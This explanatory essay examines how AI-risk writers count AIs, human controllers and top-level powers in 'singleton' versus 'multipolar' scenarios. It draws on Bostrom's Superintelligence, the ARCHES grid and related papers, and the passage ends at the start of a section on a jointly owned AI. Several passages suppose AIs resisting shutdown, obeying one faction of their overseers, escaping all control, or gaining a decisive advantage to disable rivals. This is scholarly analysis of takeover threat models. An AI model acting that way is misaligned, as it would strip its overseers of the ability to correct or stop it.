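# Singleton or multipolar: how many AIs, and how many people controlling them

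## What "singleton" and "multipolar" were counting

Writers on the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort possible futures by how many powers end up at the top of the world order. In a singleton, there is one decision-making agency at the highest level, and no other can overrule it. A multipolar world has several powers at the top, none able to overrule the rest, and its opposite is "unipolar". Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced "singleton" in informal remarks in 2002 and later popularized both terms in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines whose intellect far exceeds that of any human.

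People draw practical conclusions from whether a scenario is classed as singleton or multipolar. In *Paths to singleton*, an attempt to map the arguments about how advanced AI might arrive, Hoffman reasons that if one agent is going to control everything, getting that agent's values right may be the only problem that matters. In a multipolar world, it may be more important to build institutions that keep humans and machines cooperating. The classification could refer to the number of AI systems or the number of humans who direct them, and I suspect it conflates the two. This is a reading of the literature, not the published thesis of any particular author, and whether it is right depends on the wording of the texts.

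### Four worlds, two labels

An AI system's principal is a person or institution it acts for and takes instructions from. A controller is a principal who can also stop, change or replace the system. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot for a recipe is a principal, while the company that runs the chatbot is a controller.

Suppose that AI has taken over running the world's power stations, ports and weapons. There might be one system or thousands, with one controller or many. A president might have sole command of a single system, or thirty governments might own one jointly and vote on what it should do. The president might instead command thousands of systems, or every government and large company might have systems of its own.

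| World | A singleton if | Multipolar if |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, one controller | no other power can resist the president | rival states have no AI but keep nuclear weapons that deter the president |
| One AI, many controllers | the vote binds all thirty governments | any government can walk out and defend itself |
| Many AIs, one controller | no other power can resist the president | the president rules one bloc among several |
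| Many AIs, many controllers | a world republic makes law for all of them and can enforce it | no such republic exists |

Either label can fit any row. Predicting a singleton therefore leaves open both how many AIs there will be and how many people will control them. The table also omits the case where an AI has escaped everyone who could once have stopped it and so has zero controllers, which is a concern in much of the literature.

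Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 grid has a cell for each of the four worlds. "Singleton" is an older term that Bostrom designed to answer a different question.

### The 2005 note

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The count is relative to a region. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, and a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

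Bostrom's examples show that a singleton need not be a machine. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else was strong enough to endanger the machine or frustrate its plans. Bostrom also includes the "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. A singleton might form without anybody taking power, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. Those values and the people who hold them would together be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense.

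The oddest example is a moral code that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people live by it and can detect and punish cheats, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. This world need not contain any AI, and either everybody or nobody could be said to be in charge of it.

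A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A superintelligent machine serving as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to guarantee security or a few other background conditions. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the rigidity and meddling that people associate with large bureaucracies, though some would.

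The examples all have the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each party has reason to act alone. "Singleton" and "multipolar" therefore describe the number of top-level agencies, meaning decision-makers that no other can overrule. Such an agency may be a person, a parliament, a machine or a mixture, and it can include any number of AIs and any number of humans.

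Bostrom's case for a singleton of a good type follows from that shared ability. It could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war. It could prevent a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone was racing for, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson had derived in a model. If it existed early enough, it could stop a single state, clique or individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everybody else. It could also change which traits succeed where competition among many agents would breed traits nobody values.

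The main argument against a singleton is that a single failure could affect everyone. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions seep in, and its neighbours serve as a model for reformers or even invade. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests, as a partial remedy, that a good singleton might deliberately keep a diversity of societies within itself. A singleton would also have administrative costs, and creating one could be dangerous, especially by force in what the note calls "a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers". "Multipolar" here refers to the number of agencies, as "singleton" does in the definition.

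None of these arguments depends on how many machines there are. A world republic would end an arms race as surely as a superintelligence would, provided that each could enforce its decisions. The lack of neighbours is equally bad whether a dictator has one AI, a million or none. Bostrom did think that AI made a singleton more likely, by giving one agency a decisive lead or by improving surveillance, but he treated AI as a possible cause of a singleton, not as part of its definition.

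The note closes with the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom judged this more likely true than not. The main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence for a final count of one, since the number of great powers could stop falling at two or three. Bostrom also names cryptography as a technology that might make a singleton less likely.

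### Projects, machines and powers in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the definition almost unchanged. Chapter 5 again defines a singleton abstractly, so it could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a set of global norms with effective enforcement, or an alien overlord. The book adds the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. It thus distinguishes being able to form a singleton from actually forming one.

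Bostrom illustrates how such a lead could arise with a race between two projects. "Takeoff" is the climb from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it, and the "crossover" is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches even the crossover in month fifteen. Although the two takeoffs overlap, the leader has those three months to disable its competitor and make its control permanent.

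Bostrom uses three different units within a few pages. He opens the chapter by asking whether there will be one superintelligent "power" or many. The competitors in the race are projects, meaning groups of people with a machine. His historical evidence is about states, and for six military and space technologies, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, he finds gaps between the first and second country of roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months.

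After asking whether the front-runner will gain a decisive advantage and whether it would then form a singleton, Bostrom asks how large the winning project would be, and measures size by "how many people's desires would be controlling its design". He also separates the people who build a system from the people who decide whether, when and how it gets built. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The US military controlled the scientists and engineers, the government directed the military, and the government ultimately answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. The number of people in charge of this one project therefore depends on which level of control one counts.

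The atomic case is also an example of a potential singleton that didn't involve AI. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons and may have had a decisive advantage. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on the matter. Stalin rejected it. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on the chapter, a participant cited the American monopoly as a case of decisive advantage. Grace's reply depended on how many people made up that "one" power. She said that the United States was itself a large fraction of the world, and that any small group within it would have found domination much harder.

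Bostrom does change what he is counting when he moves from having a decisive advantage to using it. Several things restrain human organisations from using one. They get less and less out of each extra resource, so they rarely gamble everything for more. They follow rules and roles instead of maximising. They are unsure what a seizure of power would lead to, and conquest would bring losses. Their members also have to fear each other. If sixty of a hundred conspirators can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on, which gives every member a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom argues that these restraints might not hold back a superintelligent machine, and that fear among members could not arise in a single unified agent.

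This is right if the machine itself holds the advantage. But if a hundred people hold it through an obedient machine, they still have each other to fear. Bostrom's conclusion about what "a future power with superintelligence" would probably do covers both cases. Some of his argument applies to the hundred people too, because superior technology makes conquest easier for anyone and good advice reduces anyone's uncertainty, but the part about internal rivalry does not. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many humans are in control, which Bostrom's wording obscures. He was aware of the difference in general. He notes in chapter 6 that a project that controls a superintelligence has a great source of power, but that the power lies more immediately in the system, which might turn on the project.

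Chapter 11, on multipolar scenarios, defines the labels partly in terms of machines. It first describes a unipolar outcome as one in which "a single superintelligence" gains a decisive advantage and uses it to establish a singleton, and a multipolar outcome as a society of "multiple competing superintelligent agencies". A world dictatorship with a thousand obedient AIs is hard to place under these definitions, because it has a singleton that no single superintelligence established. Some twenty pages later, the book gives a looser definition, under which an outcome is unipolar if a singleton arises before or during the arrival of machine intelligence, whatever the singleton consists of, so the dictatorship counts as unipolar.

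The later pages of the chapter also describe agencies made up of many machines. Bostrom takes from the researcher Carl Shulman the idea of a "superorganism", a group of brain emulations (software copies of human minds) that are all ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The members may be copies of one original, but what matters is that they share a goal. Billions of AIs could form a single power if a state staffed its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully vetted emulation and replaced each copy after a short stint, before its loyalty could drift. Rival powers might also sign a treaty and jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce it against any of them. Bostrom says this enforcer would in effect be a singleton.

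So the charge mostly fails against *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's definition counts agencies, he asks separately how many people control the winner, and he works through several cases in which many machines make up one power. But he tends to switch between "project", "superintelligence" and "power" depending on what he is discussing, and readers could easily mistake the opening of chapter 11 for the definition.

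### How later authors used the words

Some took "singleton" to mean a single AI. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) credits Bostrom with defining a singleton as "a single AGI" with a decisive strategic advantage over humans and other AIs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) The same sentence also mentions a single decision-making agency at the highest level, as if the two descriptions were equivalent. This confusion affects the paper's proposed safeguard against a singleton, which is a consortium of AGIs, with critical algorithms spread over several agents that cross-check each other and must reach consensus. If nobody could overrule that consortium, it would be a singleton by the 2005 definition.

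*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reports the definition correctly, including the part about agency, but puts it under a heading about "single AI dominance" and contrasts the singleton with a world in which many AIs compete. It reasonably objects that an AI might not want to control the world, and that a power with superintelligence might never get far enough ahead to do so. Even if both objections are sound, they don't show that there will be many AIs, because a world with no singleton might contain one AI and several nuclear-armed states.

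The phrase "AI singleton", which now appears in teaching material, builds in the same reading, since it means an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. The phrase is harmless as a name for one kind of singleton. A newer pair of labels, "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism", likewise contrasts one ultimate AGI in control of everything with a large number of AIs of roughly comparable power. These terms count machines and leave out the number of people in control, rather than merging the two numbers.

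Leaving out human controllers can be a deliberate choice. The most careful example is a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on what they call the polarity problem. They call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. They assume that the AIs seek power and act on their own goals, so there are no human controllers to include in the model. Humans appear as a weak party that might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do.

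The model has an attacker, which is the first AGI, and a defender, the second. Write *LT* for the time by which the second lags behind the first, *AT* for the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and *DT* for the time the second needs to mount a defence. The outcome is unipolar when

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The duration of takeoff cancels out, because both AGIs have to go through it. The inequality favours the attacker, since the defender has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. In one illustration, the lag is months, attack and defence take days, and defence takes about half as long as attack. With plausible weights on the possible orderings of these three times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 92 percent for a unipolar outcome. They consider this bad news because they tentatively think multipolar outcomes are safer. If each new AGI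 has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner has only a ten percent chance of being friendly, while about ten percent of a large population will be friendly and able to speak up for humans. They grant that long wars among the AGIs could reverse this judgment.

Two of these steps depend on who builds and controls the AIs. The ten percent argument works only if the draws are independent. If one company trained all the AIs in the same way, they could all share a single mistake, and a hundred of them would be closer to one draw than to a hundred. The authors also suggest reading a passage of *Superintelligence* as an argument about the size of *LT*. In that passage, Bostrom describes a "headwind" that slows a front-runner. Followers copy its ideas, and governments may tax it, expropriate it or break it up under antitrust law. These pressures act on firms, so they delay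 an autonomous AGI only while a firm still controls it.

Hoffman counts machines differently, defining a singleton as a single superintelligent agent in control of everything. Agents that share a utility function (a ranking of outcomes that guides all their choices) coordinate so well that they can be treated as one agent, even if there are a million copies. This is close to Bostrom's superorganism, and it means the number of separate machines doesn't matter to the analysis. Hoffman also calls humanity's present situation multipolar, so the agents can include people and their organisations. The framework does not cover a set of AIs with different goals that all obey the same government.

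Other writers continued to count powers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) defines multipolar scenarios as those with "multiple AI-enabled superpowers" and unipolar scenarios as those with just one. This definition doesn't specify how many AI systems each superpower runs or how many people govern it. It is Bostrom's count with the added condition that the powers be AI-enabled, though the stories that follow are about automated companies. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* also treats AI as something a power has. It takes the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom and examines whether an AI technology could give a state superpower, such as the United States or China, that advantage.

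Some texts change the unit they are counting partway through. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* asks how likely it is that "one nation/project/AI" could get far ahead of everyone else, and draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when a few leading nations always kept each other in check. That comparison is relevant to nations but much less informative about whether AIs, or projects inside a single nation, would check each other, and the slashes obscure this difference. Raemon and Dakara's forum definition, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, rules out a takeover by any "single AI or agent", which covers both but doesn't indicate that the number of AIs might differ from the number of agents. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading-group post on chapter 11, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. It later suggests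 researching how likely one superintelligence is compared with many intelligences, using Bostrom's data on time lags between large projects as evidence.

The clearest example of merging the number of AIs with the number of people controlling them is a recent workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026). It defines a singleton as a state in which one agent, "either an AI system or the organization controlling it", monopolises overwhelming intelligence. In the multipolar scenario, the agents are states or corporations that share the technology among them. Inoue then fits both scenarios to Aristotle's classification of governments, which asks how many rule and for whose benefit. The singleton is classed as rule by one person. If alignment succeeds, meaning roughly that the AI's goals are compatible with human values, the result is a philosopher king or a monarchy,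 and if it fails, a tyranny. Multipolar worlds are classed as rule by the few, and are probably oligarchies. Rule by the many is a third scenario, an interdependent "ecosystem" of AIs, people and companies.

Aristotle's classification depends on the number of rulers, which the "either ... or" hides. An organisation is not one person, and Bostrom's democratic world republic is a singleton that would belong with rule by the many. The "either ... or" also undermines the test for whether a singleton is good or bad. Suppose a small junta owns the only superintelligence and the machine does precisely what the junta wants. Alignment has succeeded as engineering, but the outcome is a tyranny. Inoue can link successful alignment to good kingship only by treating the AI as the ruler and humanity at large as the party it aligns with. If the ruler is instead "the organization controlling it", it is an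 open question whose values the machine has adopted, and the classification depends on the answer.

On the wording alone, the charge is true of Inoue and partly true of texts that change units partway through, including AI Impacts and *Superintelligence 17*. It is not true of Bostrom's note or Critch's gloss, which count a third thing, powers at the top. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein counted superintelligences and assumed away human control, which is legitimate as long as nobody applies their conclusions to machines that still have owners.

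Kaj Sotala (2016), blogging as xuenay, came close to separating the number of AIs from the number of people controlling them. Sotala replaced the usual pair with three cases: a single AI, several AIs with shared goals, and several AIs with different goals. The second seemed most likely if one actor had made all the AIs. But one organisation might also deploy several AIs for different purposes and find them in conflict, perhaps because it had assumed that their tasks would never overlap. Both situations involve several AIs and one human principal, so "multipolar" describes neither well. Sotala also noted that AIs can be difficult to count. If they share information so completely that several can work on the same data at once, it is hard to distinguish many collaborating AIs from one AI with many subunits. The difference may only be one of degree, and it is most meaningful when each system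 has developed its own concepts and has to translate what the others send.

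## The 2020 grid of human stakeholders and AI systems

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a course on AGI safety in 2018 and noticed that students equivocated about which kind of scenario they meant. He therefore began to state how many humans and how many AI systems a scenario contained, according to the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). His observation is close to the criticism that the usual labels merge these two numbers, although he was describing his students, not *Superintelligence* or any other text.

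Critch and Krueger published the terms in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. *ARCHES* describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which humans hand a task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger preferred this framing partly because it doesn't require an AI to have a point of view. They call the humans "stakeholders", which is roughly what "principals" means in this report. The number of humans always comes first, so single/multi means one human and several AIs.

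### The four cells

Single/single delegation is one person relying on one AI. Critch and Krueger compare it to a chief executive, Alice, who hands work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand what Bob can do (comprehension), explain what she wants (instruction), and be able to revoke his building access or fire him if he behaves erratically (control). All three come up again in the other cells, where they are harder to achieve.

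A company with a fleet of delivery robots is an example of single/multi. The robots could get in each other's way even if each one has been told separately what the company wants, so somebody has to divide up the work and decide how much freedom each robot has. It may also help to add a unit whose only job is to coordinate the rest.

In multi/single delegation, several people or institutions share one AI. Critch's example in the Future of Life Institute interview is the United States, China and Russia trying to agree on a global cyber-security protocol run by an AI. A committee in charge of such an AI has problems that a lone user doesn't. A member who suspects that the AI is dangerous may hesitate to propose shutting it down if it could learn of the proposal and make a shutdown harder. The members may disagree about facts as well as aims, and Critch and Stuart Russell had already proved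 a theorem about that case.

Two self-driving cars meeting on a road, each with a passenger, are a small example of multi/multi. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep a customer, while respecting the other vehicle. If Uber's and Waymo's cars learned to intimidate each other to win lane changes, they could endanger both cars' passengers. Thousands of cars can also create traffic jams that nobody intends.

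### Two counting rules

An institution counts as one human stakeholder if it is so united and well organised that an AI could model it as a single person. Critch and Krueger leave open when this is true. It probably depends on the decision. Officials in a transport ministry might agree on what their traffic system is for but disagree about whether to switch it off.

AI systems count as several if they are operationally separate, meaning that they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with a lot of communication inside each unit and relatively little between them. A thousand processors that constantly share everything they compute would be one system, while two data centres that occasionally exchange messages would be two. There is no exact threshold, and according to the paper, it can be useful to view the same machines both ways.

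So "single" means different things on the two sides of the slash. Humans count as one when they are united in purpose, and machines when they are closely connected. Hoffman counts a million copies of an AI with exactly the same goal as one agent, and Bostrom calls them a single "superorganism" in his book, but by operational separation they are a million systems. Critch and Krueger count them separately because an engineer who treats the whole fleet as one agent will overlook the difficult questions about how its parts share the work.

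*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts every running instance as an agent, even if an organisation started all of them from one specification, because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. Two people who agree on all the facts about a company's computers could therefore report very different numbers of AIs if they use different counting rules. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the number needs to state which rule they used.

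### Why single/single may not last

Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with single/single delegation, and Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay there for long. Imagine that a small laboratory builds one powerful system, and that the system does what the laboratory wants. They describe four ways in which this arrangement could change:

- Outsiders see how much the system can do and seek to own it or share control of it.
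- The creators fall out over how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question.
- The creators copy the system and sell the copies.
- Rival research groups see what is possible and replicate it.

Single/single becomes multi/single when outsiders win a share of control or the creators quarrel. Sales and replication lead to multi/multi. The paper calls this the multiplicity thesis: soon after one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, others will probably have incentives to share control of it, and somebody will probably have an incentive to reproduce its capabilities.

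This is a fairly modest claim about incentives. Critch put it more strongly in the Future of Life Institute interview, calling multiple instances of any powerful technology nearly inevitable. He also described the obvious way to avoid this, which is to make the first system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building another. He accepted the logic but thought the plan politically and socially crazy. People who announce a plan to take over the world and then save it will alienate those whose cooperation they need. And if ten laboratories were working on a safe takeover, one of them might wrongly conclude that it had found one.

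These are reasons not to attempt a takeover, but they don't show that one would fail. A group with a decisive strategic advantage could close three of the four pathways by refusing to share its system, declining to sell copies and stopping its rivals. Only a quarrel among the creators would remain, since it starts inside the winning group. The multiplicity thesis is therefore compatible with Bostrom's singleton hypothesis. The two are also compatible because everyone who buys a copy might live under the same world government.

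The list also leaves out the case in which a laboratory copies its system and keeps all the copies. That would be single/multi, with one institution controlling a growing number of AI systems. The thesis as worded allows this outcome, but the pathway about copying assumes that the creators want to sell.

### Would people cope?

If powerful AIs spread to many owners, people might manage the results by ordinary means. Critch and Krueger call this the optimistic view, and their main evidence is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the production of chemicals called CFCs. States signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Another example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy and has governed the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code". On this view, nobody urgently needs technical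 methods for multi/multi delegation before powerful AI arrives.

On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without such methods. The paper's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The paper attributes the crash to competing firms' trading algorithms. It also cites the First World War, when generals' tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. In a thought experiment, half of humanity suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might leap ahead, but the fastest-growing industries might also wreck the environment, or people might use their new abilities to seize power. Giving everybody a powerful and obedient AI could be similarly destabilising.

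The ozone case and the flash crash differ most in speed. Negotiators had years to respond to the damage from CFCs, but nobody could have negotiated a treaty during the half-hour crash. The Montreal Protocol is therefore reassuring about slow harms and much less so about fast ones. The crash is weak evidence for a different reason. It involved many firms as well as many programs, so we can't tell from it whether the number of firms or the number of programs caused the damage. The First World War shows that technology can outpace coordination among several great powers even without AI.

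Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view is right. They instead offer a value judgement, which they call the precautionary view, that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers, because pessimistic predictions are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Part of their case is that research on single/single delegation helps people understand the other three cells, but a breakthrough in it also makes AIs easier to sell, and the customers' AIs will then interact in ways that the designers never studied. As Critch told the Future of Life Institute, a company can't ship a powerful system if it can't get the system to do what anybody wants. There is a separate dispute over whether work on single/single delegation would be enough by itself.

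### A grid of research directions, not of dangers

Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020) uses the four cells to arrange a research programme rather than to classify catastrophes. Each cell has a part on comprehension, one on instruction and one on control, which makes twelve compartments. Of the 29 research directions, twelve are under single/single, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. The small number under multi/multi doesn't imply that Critch and Krueger thought it least important, because they list each direction under the earliest heading to which it is relevant. Work on making AIs transparent, for example, appears under single/single even though a committee would benefit from it too. Critch's website says the report had two goals, which were to show how varied research relates to human survival and to introduce the concept of "prepotence".

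A prepotent AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. It need not be superintelligent. The catastrophe that Critch and Krueger want to prevent is the deployment of a prepotent AI that leaves the Earth unsurvivable for humans. They sort such events with a series of questions about the developers:

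| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Was there no single team mainly responsible for the AI? | 1a, uncoordinated development |
| Did the team fail to recognise that the AI was or would become prepotent? | 1b, unrecognised prepotence |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become unsurvivable? | 1c, unrecognised misalignment |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | 1d, involuntary deployment |
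| Did the team permit it? | 1e, voluntary deployment |

Types 1b to 1e depend on what the developers knew and intended. Type 1a depends on the number of development teams, which can differ from both the number of people an AI serves and the number of AIs. In the paper's example, Group A runs a powerful AI that manages the development of other machine-learning systems but lacks one ability that would make it prepotent. Group B publishes an algorithm, Group A's system learns of it and acquires the missing ability, and nobody can stop the system any longer. This case is type 1a because neither group was solely responsible for what the AI became, even though it looks like single/single, with one AI and, until it acquired that ability, one group in charge of it.

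The same type of risk can also appear in several cells. Unrecognised prepotence, for example, could arise in single/single if one team underestimates one machine, or in single/multi if one company deploys many modest AIs that cooperate unexpectedly well and turn out to be able to bargain with states.

Conversely, one scenario can belong to several types. Critch and Krueger imagine a war between AIs that makes the Earth uninhabitable. If the developers were also at war, this would be uncoordinated development, or voluntary deployment if one side knew how the war would end. If the developers didn't expect the war, it could be 1b, 1c or 1d. Critch and Krueger treat the warring machines together as one "aggregate AI system". They define an AI system broadly enough to include any collection of automated decision-making units, even "societies of machines". The machines would count as at least two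 systems if they were counted by operational separation. Both counts can be right, because an engineer who wants to prevent the war needs to see two systems, and somebody assessing whether humans could survive it needs to consider their combined effect.

Later work sometimes treats the number of AIs as a kind of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, has a category for multi-agent risks. One anonymous expert suspected that these were really a mechanism behind another category, because people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents. Another comment was that multi-agent systems worsen many other risks. Both remarks suggest that the number of AIs is a condition that makes various dangers more or less likely, which is closer to how the 2020 report treats it.

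### "At most one" powerful AI

In one passage, about research on the relationships that form among AIs, what Critch and Krueger would recommend depends on the number of AIs. These relationships include cooperation, rivalry and more complicated ones that people don't yet have words for. If they proved manageable, powerful AIs might keep one another in check. If they proved too complex to arrange safely, researchers could advise humanity to develop at most one very powerful AI, or none if multi/single delegation were also too hard.

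The final condition is only visible if people and AIs are counted separately. Building a single AI removes the danger of conflict between AIs, but it does not resolve disagreements among the people the AI is supposed to serve, who in this case are the whole of human civilisation. A reader who knew only that a "unipolar" path was safer might overlook those disagreements. The separate counts therefore change the advice in this case, although the advice depends on research results that nobody had in 2020.

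The same passage calls a future with several powerful AIs a "multi-polar" development path. The term there refers to the number of AIs, whereas a year later Critch used "multipolar" for worlds with several AI-enabled superpowers. The grid separated the two numbers but evidently didn't fix the meaning of the older word. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise has a "polarity" dimension with two values, single-agent and multi-agent, which don't show how many people are in control.

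### What the grid leaves out

The number of humans in the grid starts at one, so none of its four cells covers AIs that nobody controls. Critch and Krueger do consider this possibility, pointing out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are hard to shut down by legitimate means. They also describe automated companies that take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can supply each other without human workers or customers. Humans would have nothing left to trade and therefore no leverage. They classify this scenario as uncoordinated development because no one would be responsible for the machine economy as a whole.

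The grid also doesn't distinguish the people an AI serves from the people who control it, since "stakeholder" can mean either. The passenger in a self-driving car is a stakeholder, and so is the manufacturer that can change its software. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that an AI could look after you without letting you control it. He said his own interest was in helping several parties share control of a system, which might leave one of them unhappy but would at least stop them fighting. The grid includes control as one of the three abilities in each cell, but the number before the slash doesn't show who has it.

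Even an accurate count of AIs and the people controlling them leaves out how those people make decisions. Critch and Krueger consider two rules for a committee that can shut down an AI. One requires every member to agree, which lets a single member keep a dangerous system running. The other lets any member act alone, so one nervous or malicious person can turn off a system that a city depends on.

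Finally, the grid does not record the number of top-level agencies, which is what defines Bostrom's "singleton". Reid and colleagues record something similar on a smaller scale when they sort multi-agent systems by the governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline; several organisations may accept shared rules, as in a marketplace with binding terms; or there may be no central authority, as in encounters on the open internet. The marketplace and the open internet would both usually be multi/multi in the 2020 grid, though a company has far more protection in the marketplace.

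*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, classifies sessions by who has authority over the agents. A session has a single principal if all its agents answer to the same principal, however many agents there are. It has multiple principals if at least two independent parties have their own agents and none has authority over the others' agents. Three states that jointly own one AI fit neither description, unless they count as one institution. The protocol also allows an automated system to be a principal if somebody has delegated authority to it, which would blur the grid's division between humans and AIs.

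The following table separates the three numbers. A state counts as one principal here, and people who merely benefit from an AI don't count.

| World | Principals | AI systems | Top-level agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator rules the Earth through one AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dictator rules the Earth through a million AIs | 1 | 1 million | 1 |
| The US, China and Russia share one cyber-security AI but keep their own armies | 3 | 1 | at least 3 |
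| A world republic enforces its laws on citizens who each have an AI | billions | billions | 1 |
| Rival superpowers each run many AIs | several | many | several |
| One AI looks after everybody, takes no instructions, and nobody can stop it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated companies with no owners compete, and humans can't stop them | 0 | many | several |

Four of these worlds are singletons, and they have anywhere from zero to billions of principals. The republic and the rival superpowers are in the same cell of the grid but have different numbers of top-level agencies. If the ownerless companies began to act as a single agency, their world would also become a singleton, with the same number of machines.

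### The case for not bothering

A defender of the old labels could accept all of this and still say that merging the two numbers does no harm. If AIs have escaped human control, only the number of AIs matters, because their former controllers no longer affect what happens. If AIs obey perfectly, only the number of controllers matters, because a million AIs would carry out the same wishes as one. Either way, a single number is enough, and readers can tell which one from the author's assumptions about control, as they can with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein.

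This is a good argument, and it would explain why so many writers have managed with one pair of words, but it covers only the two extremes. An AI might obey its owner on most matters but resist being switched off, or it might obey one faction of the committee that is supposed to oversee it. The number of AIs and the number of people controlling them could then both matter.

The extremes themselves are also open to some doubt. The number of people who used to control an AI may not matter once it has escaped, but the number of people and teams involved can affect whether it escapes. Group A might have kept control of its system if Group B had not been working separately. The defender can reply that this concerns how a world comes about, not what it is like. That reply is fair if the aim is only to describe outcomes, but much less so if the aim is to prevent one.

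For obedient AIs, the argument depends on what "obey perfectly" means. Critch and Krueger note that it is unclear whether a set of AIs is aligned when each member serves its own stakeholder or when the whole set does. The difference can matter even with one human in charge. They compare shutting down many AIs to a hospital where one doctor can safely take a sick day but all of them can't at once. If every AI in a hospital were told to shut down safely, and each followed a procedure that would be safe if it alone shut down, patients could still die. The defender could reply that these AIs didn't obey perfectly, because their controller didn't want anyone to die. But then perfect obedience requires the AIs to coordinate, and the number of AIs affects how hard that is.

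## One AI acting for people with different beliefs: a theorem

If two countries that are considering building a very powerful AI together can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave neither much time to make its system safe. This possibility led Critch, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), to ask what a jointly owned AI would have to do to appeal to both owners. Critch and Russell developed the answer in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) and, with Nishant Desai, in a 2018 version titled *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

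The theorem covers the simplest case of multi/single delegation. There is only one AI, and nobody doubts that it will do what it was built to do. Its two principals, Alice and Bob, want different things and expect different things to happen. The mathematics is the same whether they are two nations or a couple with a household robot, and it extends to any number of principals.

### Combining aims with fixed weights

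The machine follows a policy, a complete plan for what to do after anything it might observe. Alice and Bob choose the policy before they switch the machine on. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would improve one person's prospects without worsening the other's. Such a policy can still be unfair, for example by serving Alice and ignoring Bob. But if a policy isn't Pareto-optimal, Alice and Bob are passing up a change that at least one of them wants and neither has reason to oppose.

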